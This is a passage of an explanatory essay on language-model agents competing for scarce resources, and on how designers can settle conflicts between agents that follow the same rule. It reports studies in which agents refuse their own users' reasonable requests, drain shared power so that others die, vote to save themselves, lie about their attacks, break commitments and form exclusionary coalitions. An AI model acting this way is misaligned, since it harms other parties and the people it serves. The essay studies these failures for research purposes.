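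More than half of Claude's agents died in a game that all of them could have survived. Judging by Mohammadi and Yavari's figures for the power each group gained, these agents emptied the battery, so they must have divided it unequally. For example, if two agents take 5 units each, they survive but leave nothing for the other two. The agents refused to harm people outside the group, but this did not help them divide the battery fairly among themselves.

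Scarcity made some models use the grid more, but it wasn't the main reason they used it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid 31 times per game when power was scarce and still used it 20 times when each agent started with 30 units, more than twice what it needed.

Mohammadi and Yavari then tried an intervention on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. After an agent used the grid, the software added a line to its next description about a strong sense of guilt and an impulse to put things right. A similar line about satisfaction followed a gift of power or time spent at a meeting place. In the hardest version, use of the grid fell from 36 times per game to about 8 for Gemini and from 31 to about 7 for Qwen. (They call Gemini's fall a 54 percent reduction, but it is a fall of 54 percentage points, from 69 percent of turns to 15, so the real reduction is more than three quarters.)

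Describing the guilt in the original instructions worked almost as well for Gemini, with 8.5 uses per game, but much less well for Qwen, with about 21. When power was plentiful, the plain instructions worked slightly better for both. The intervention also required no sacrifice, because the line about guilt appeared only after an agent had used the grid once, and by then the agent had enough power to last the whole game.

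### Voting on who has to leave

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, set up a simulation very like the boat of five. Five agents live off a lake for twelve rounds, and each needs seven fish per round. The fish left after each catch double, up to a limit that falls to 56. Once the limit reaches 56, the agents can take 28 fish a round without running the lake down, enough to feed exactly four of them. They discuss what to do, write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. A law can limit catches, redistribute savings or exile an agent.

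Rehm used eight models, including some from 2026 such as GPT-5.4 Mini, though none of the strongest available when the study appeared in September. In 40 games, only one group reached the end without anyone starving. The agents often proposed exile, but rarely voted for it when they could see whom it would remove. Of 118 such proposals, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of those 91 passed. It exiled four of the five agents, including the one that proposed it, and three of those four voted for it. This was the group that avoided starvation, though only one agent remained at a lake that could have fed four.

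Rehm next had the models vote on one fixed law that exiled a named agent, and varied the circumstances and a single added sentence. Without an added sentence, models voted for their own exile 4 percent of the time when fish were plentiful and 34 percent when the lake couldn't feed everyone. When food was short, a sentence about duty to the community raised the figure to 91 percent, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Each figure comes from 80 votes, so chance can't explain these differences.

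In another of Rehm's experiments, a law that exiled a named agent at once got 8 percent of the votes. When the same law would exile someone only in a later round, it got 55 percent, and models supported it equally often whether it would remove them or another agent. This fits the argument for agreeing to a method in advance, since the voters didn't yet know who would lose. But a law that exiled one unnamed agent immediately got only 15 percent, so delay seems to have mattered more than uncertainty about the victim. The software carried out every law the agents passed, so they couldn't back out, and Hobbes's worry about a loser who resists never arose.

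Giving the group 100 units of savings at the start did more to prevent starvation than allowing it to pass laws. The savings could have fed the fifth agent for all twelve rounds, which would take 84 units. Eleven of 40 groups avoided starvation, and ten of those eleven kept all five members. Eleven groups also avoided starvation when the models could reason at greater length, but all eleven removed at least one member.

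Agents can also be too generous. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes another shared-resource game, in which groups that began as altruists sometimes harvested too little and starved. Their failure resembles that of two swimmers who both follow "always yield".

### Do copies of a model share a moral rule?

Two copies of GPT-4o don't necessarily share a moral rule, because a language model can produce text that fits many different rules. In Rehm's fishery, one sentence switched a model from nearly always refusing exile to nearly always accepting it. Even after the same prompt, two copies can behave differently, because the software usually chooses among likely words partly at random. In longer games, they also receive different messages and build up different memories.

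When Qwen 3.5 122B proposed an exile law, it voted for the law 85 percent of the time if a preview named another agent as the victim, but only 3 percent of the time if the preview named Qwen itself. This looks like the agent-relative rule "save yourself", but we can't tell from the votes alone whether the model was following any rule.

Researchers can reduce uncertainty about which moral rule an agent follows by assigning the rule themselves. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates language-model agents, each with a moral type that the others can see, and includes a version with scarce resources. An agent may still not act as its assigned type requires.

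In *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski write the agents' rule directly into the program and use no language models. In their version of the Sugarscape simulation, 250 agents start in tribes and can kill poorer members of other tribes. In a greedy society, every agent moves wherever it can gain the most, including what it can take from a victim. In a utilitarian society, every agent chooses the move that would bring the most total happiness to everyone affected. Some greedy societies also receive a small regular income.

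No society mixes the two rules, so when greedy tribes fight, both sides follow the same agent-relative rule. The table shows how many of 200 societies died out within 5,000 steps. "Loot" is the most a killer can take from a victim.

| Tribes | Loot | Greedy | Greedy with income | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

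Adding a fourth tribe gave the greedy agents more potential victims, but raising the loot did far more damage. The regular income protected greedy societies well until killing became more profitable. With four tribes and the lower loot, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski report that combat killed nearly 17 percent of a greedy population in each of the first 25 steps. That figure must be closer to a peak than an average, because 25 steps at that rate would leave only two or three of the 250 agents alive if none were born. Utilitarian societies had about half as much combat in the same period.

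These results fit the earlier comparison of "save yourself" with agent-neutral rules. But the utilitarians still killed each other, and a society can survive even if many of its members die. Food in Sugarscape also grows back, unlike a plank. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski leave for later work how many greedy agents a utilitarian society could withstand.

### What a simulated death means

In these tests, an agent's death is mostly just text in the language model's prompt. The model doesn't change when the agent dies, and it can play the same agent again in the next trial. In *The Energy Society* (2026), an agent uses up its allowance by producing text and stops operating when the allowance runs out. Even so, the paper uses "survival" only as an analogy.

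The instructions also influence the result. Mohammadi and Yavari told their agents that survival was their primary goal, so an agent that took too much from the battery may have been following that instruction. Masumori and Ikegami set no such goal but told their agents they could "attack and kill" others for energy. Softer wording made little difference in their preliminary tests.

Simulated agents can be aggressive without having anything like an instinct. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that could attack one another while using up a shared resource, and compared them with simple programs that had fixed preferences. The simple programs could partly explain what the language models did. The language models also misled others about their next attack, even without permission to lie. Two agents like these couldn't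 safely settle who gets the plank by calling out random numbers, because either might lie about its number.

Simulated agents also can't easily stand in for shipwrecked people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared a language model with humans in repeated cooperation games. The model reproduced several features of how cooperation rose and fell in the group, but not how individuals behaved.

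The tests are better evidence of how a particular model will act under particular instructions. This is useful because companies also direct working agents through written instructions. If those agents compete for something scarce, a sentence about duty or self-interest in their instructions could change their behavior too, though we can't tell from Rehm's votes by how much.

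## How can designers keep machines with the same rules from colliding?

Suppose a company gives all its care robots the same instruction: save your own patient. Two of the robots reach an oxygen cylinder at the same moment. Each has a patient who will die without it, and it holds enough for only one. If the robots struggle over the cylinder, they break it half the time, and otherwise each is equally likely to win, so each patient has a 25 percent chance of living.

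A public lottery would raise each patient's chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, so each robot does better for its patient by agreeing beforehand to draw. But once a robot has lost the draw, its patient will die if the robot keeps the agreement and has a 25 percent chance if the robot fights. A human loser may have a moral duty to comply, but nothing in these robots' instructions would stop them from fighting. If one loser in five fights, each patient's chance falls to 45 percent. If every loser fights, it falls back to 25 percent.

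Designers therefore need a way for the robots to choose one patient and a way to make the losing robot let go.

### Agents that serve different people

Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015) described this kind of problem in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, years before companies built agents out of language models. Their French project, ETHICAA, aimed to design machines that could manage ethical conflicts, including those that "stem from a single or different ethical frameworks". They thought a conflict could arise within one machine, between a machine and the principles of the system it belongs to, between a machine and a person, or among several machines and people.

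Belloni and colleagues give the example of a group of personal assistants, programs that arrange meetings for their users. A user is busy at a certain time and is happy for one colleague to know why, but not another. The assistants have to find a time that suits everyone, and the researchers ask whether an assistant could lie when the group's interests conflict with its user's.

According to the paper, such conflicts have no single right solution. Agents could delay the decision, hand it to someone else, give up a goal, look for new information or let one of them take charge. For the two robots, a long delay is fatal, and their instruction forbids giving up the goal. The paper proposed a research plan and didn't test any of these options.

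*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains why giving both robots the same instruction doesn't help. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetrical aims, but they don't share an aim the way teammates who win or lose together do. This difference is close to the one between agent-relative and agent-neutral rules.

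Hammond and colleagues conclude that alignment is not enough. They call an AI system aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organization it works for. Both care robots are perfectly aligned with their patients, yet half their struggles kill both patients. Hammond and colleagues add that few real conflicts are pure contests in which one side can gain only what the other loses. The two patients, for example, both gain if the robots don't fight.

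Users have good reasons to want loyal agents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 language models that acted for one person while talking to another with different interests, such as a buyer who asks for the seller's lowest price. Nine failed in at most about 20 percent of the tests. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing their own user's reasonable requests. The methods Li and Shi tried for reducing leaks of private information increased these refusals.

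A care robot that protects its patient's interests this closely also has a reason to hide facts that weaken his claim, such as the fact that he could last another ten minutes without oxygen. The loyalty that patients want therefore makes it harder for others to find out who needs the cylinder most.

### Six remedies

Designers can use a fixed order, a rule that the robot holding the cylinder keeps it, a random draw or an arbiter to choose a patient. A common aim gives the losing robot a reason to accept the choice, and a binding commitment prevents it from refusing. The table compares how these approaches handle four kinds of problems.

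| Remedy | The robots have different information | One robot lies about its priority | The connection fails | The other robot follows another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | No problem with serial numbers; a serious one if the order depends on need | Hard with serial numbers that others can check, easy with need | Works if each robot already knows the other's rank | Both may claim the cylinder, or neither |
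| The holder keeps it | Fails if each thinks it was first | A robot can claim it was first | Works if they can see each other | The other may seize the cylinder |
| Random draw | No problem | A robot can deny the result | Fails unless they drew earlier | The other may ignore the result |
| Arbiter | Can combine what both know | Has to check their claims | Needs a default rule | Works only if both accept its authority |
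| Common aim | Both have a reason to share what they know | Neither has a reason to lie | Both may take the cylinder, or neither | A loyal robot gets it every time |
| Binding commitment | May rest on a mistake | May enforce the result of a lie | Works if they made it earlier and it needs no messages | Doesn't restrain a robot that never made one |

### Choosing a patient

The simplest fixed order ranks machines by serial number, much like the registration numbers in the single-lane road example. A car that yielded there could also protect its own passenger, but a care robot that yields lets its patient die, so a serial number alone gives it no reason to yield.

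A fixed order also favors the same patients every time, and a manufacturer could sell the best numbers to the rich. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents whose well-resourced users might monopolize appointment slots, and suggests priority queues or per-agent caps. A cap can spread appointments among more people, but it doesn't help when the only cylinder holds enough for just one patient.

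The hospital could rank patients by need instead, giving the cylinder to the patient with the lower blood oxygen. But a robot loyal to a patient at 85 percent could then help that patient by reporting 70. Readings from a sealed sensor would make lying harder, although a robot might still distort them by letting the sensor slip off its patient's finger.

If the rule is that the current holder keeps the cylinder, the robots don't need to exchange messages. But this rule favors the faster robot and encourages robots to collect cylinders before their patients need them. Hammond and colleagues give a milder example of such hoarding, an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. Designers can limit hoarding by making a claim expire unless the patient is using the oxygen, which also frees a cylinder when the robot holding it breaks down.

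The robots can make a random draw more secure than swimmers can by calling out numbers. Each robot first sends its number in an encrypted form that it can't change later. They then reveal both numbers, and the robot with the lower serial number wins if the sum is even. Neither can choose its number after seeing the other's, but a robot that sees it is about to lose can stop replying and blame the connection. If silence counts as losing, a patient could die because of a faulty radio. If the connection fails in both directions, each robot concludes that the other has lost, and both try to take the cylinder.

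Designers can avoid this by drawing lots in advance. Every morning, the hospital could load a new random ranking of all its patients into every robot. Two robots that recognize each other would then know which patient gets the cylinder without exchanging a message. The hospital would have to keep the ranking secret until a robot needed it, or a robot with a low-ranked patient might set off for the cylinder early.

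An arbiter can take more facts into account. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes rules for messages between agents whose users have no authority over one another. In its example, the coding agents of two engineers, Alice and Bob, plan to change the same files. Each agent first announces its plan. A coordinating program looks for overlaps, and an owner or an arbiter chosen in advance settles any dispute.

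If nobody settles the dispute in time, the program blocks further changes to the files. That is sensible for files, which can wait, but blocking access to the oxygen cylinder would kill both patients. An arbiter for emergencies needs a default that still gives the oxygen to someone, such as following the morning's ranking.

### Making the losing robot let go

If both robots want to save as many patients as possible, the loser has no reason to fight, as in the plank case. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with a common aim can coordinate simply by having one announce what it will do and the others follow, since they have no reason to lie to each other.

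This stops working when some robots are still loyal to one patient. A robot that wants to save the most lives will always leave the cylinder to a loyal robot, since fighting would put both patients at risk. If one robot in ten is loyal, its patient survives 92.5 percent of these encounters on average, while the other robots' patients survive 45 percent. Families would soon ask for loyal robots, and if everyone had one, every patient's chance of survival would fall to 25 percent. This trap led Gogoll and Müller to propose a mandatory ethics setting for cars.

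A designer could instead tell robots to honor the draw with robots that do the same and to fight those that don't. If one robot in ten is still loyal to its own patient, that patient has only a 25 percent chance of surviving, compared with 47.5 percent for the other robots' patients, so loyalty no longer helps the patient. But every fight still means half a life lost on average, and a robot that mistakes a broken radio for a refusal to honor the draw will start one needlessly.

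A binding commitment removes the choice of whether to honor a draw. For example, the hospital could fit the cylinder with a lock that opens only for the winner. The losing robot would gain nothing by fighting, however loyal it was to its patient, so each patient's chance really would be 50 percent.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested how much enforcement matters between two copies of one language model. In their game, the copies cross a board of colored squares and pay for each square with a chip of the same color. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs the other's help. When they could only promise to pay for each other's moves, they failed to pay 32 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for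 Qwen-3-30B. (Some failures may have happened because a player had run out of chips.)

When the software enforced agreements automatically, the average joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with one that the software could carry out directly, and 46 percent with one in ordinary language, which another model had to interpret. Players with an ordinary-language contract often treated it as a reason to refuse further trades, even when it didn't cover enough squares.

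The game is a fairly easy test, because both players can win. At the cylinder, one patient has to lose, so the temptation to break a promise is probably stronger. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes a case closer to the cylinder, in which agents divide a limited resource. One agent broke a public commitment in the final allocation, which helped to overdraw the resource.

Agents sometimes keep promises without enforcement when they expect to meet again. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents separate tasks, private deadlines and one shared machine for running programs. The agents bid for time on the machine and could negotiate in private. Some kept earlier deals to their own disadvantage, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Some also gave way to a rival that was close to its deadline.

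But others formed coalitions that shut out agents with similar claims, and some supported their position with statements that their rivals couldn't easily check. The lasting agreements appeared mainly in newer models and required agents to remember earlier tasks. A robot loyal to one patient has much less reason to build goodwill, because a favor returned next week can't help a patient who dies today.

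Binding commitments also carry risks because, as Hammond and colleagues warn, an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. A robot could commit to fighting for any cylinder, so that others had to give way or risk breaking the cylinder. If two robots did this, neither could back down.

A commitment can also outlast its purpose. If the winner's patient dies on the way, a lock that opens only for that robot wastes the oxygen, so a nurse should be able to override it. But an override is only a partial safeguard. Hammond and colleagues describe an American missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003 and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

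### Robots from different makers

Hammond and colleagues tested agents with a common aim but different conventions in a small experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull left, following Indian rules. Together, the two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training. The model is old, and opposite conventions were likely to clash, but the experiment shows how a rule that works well among agents that share it can fail when they meet agents that follow a different one.

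At the cylinder, conflicting tie-breakers could also be worse than fighting. If one maker's robots let the lower serial number win and another's let the higher number win, then when the two kinds meet, half the time both robots claim the cylinder and half the time neither does. One patient survives for every four encounters, compared with one for every two if the robots always fought. A hospital that admits both kinds should therefore require every robot to use the same tie-breaker, even if it has no view about which is best.

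### Who should get the oxygen, and who may decide?

Any clear tie-breaker that the robots obey solves the engineering problem, because it avoids the worst outcome, in which both patients die. By that standard, giving the oxygen to the richer patient works as well as a fair draw. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that when agents serve several people with conflicting interests, someone has to decide whose interests take precedence, and that this decision isn't purely technical.

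The two questions can have different answers. In the original case, half of all struggles break the cylinder, so even the strongest robot could not give its patient more than a 50 percent chance by fighting. If only one struggle in five breaks the cylinder and one robot wins 80 percent of the rest, that robot's patient has a 64 percent chance in a fight and the other patient has 16 percent. The stronger robot will refuse an even draw, but both robots will accept a draw that gives the stronger robot's patient a 70 percent chance and the other patient 30 percent.

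That agreement prevents the fight and improves both patients' chances, but it gives one patient more than twice the other's chance because his family could afford a stronger robot. Hammond and colleagues worry that unequal access to capable agents could lead to a world where "might makes right". An even draw would be fairer, but the hospital would have to impose it on the stronger robot.

The patients could also authorize a draw. Moore and Hurd's two mothers couldn't agree to one while each had a duty to save her child, but a care robot has only an instruction, which people can change. If the patients haven't agreed, the hospital seems to have a better claim to decide than the robots' manufacturer, because it owes care to both patients. But the hospital may have interests of its own, such as keeping the patients who pay most, so it should publish its rule in advance and let patients challenge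 it.

### Who answers for the result?

Belloni and colleagues consider a driverless car that another car is about to hit. If the driverless car stays in its lane, the other driver causes the crash. If it changes lanes, it may cause a different crash, for which it could be responsible. They ask how the car's software should take this responsibility into account. In the oxygen cylinder case, software that put avoiding blame first could be disastrous, because each robot might leave the oxygen alone and let both patients die.

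If the robots fight and break the cylinder, neither has malfunctioned. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes that several agents can cause harm even when each acts reasonably on the information it has. It also says that automatic methods for finding the agent responsible remain unreliable, even with the most advanced models.

Hammond and colleagues identify two legal difficulties. First, the law often holds people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, and courts have said little about what the makers and users of AI agents should foresee. Second, even when it is clear who is responsible for each agent, a court may not know how to divide the blame. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full damages from any one of the parties at fault, could help with the second.

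The first difficulty is smaller with the care robots. If a company sells robots to two patients on one ward and tells each robot to put its own patient first, it can easily foresee a conflict, so it should be held responsible for leaving out a tie-breaker. If the robots come from different companies, neither company can solve the problem alone, and the hospital that admitted both robots without a common tie-breaker probably bears more of the responsibility.

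Even when the rule works, one patient dies, and his family may ask who decided. Qian and colleagues' system records who settled each dispute, but nobody settles a dispute decided by a random draw, so the record should name whoever adopted the draw. They aren't to blame for the outcome, but they should be able to tell the family why they chose a draw and show that it was fair.
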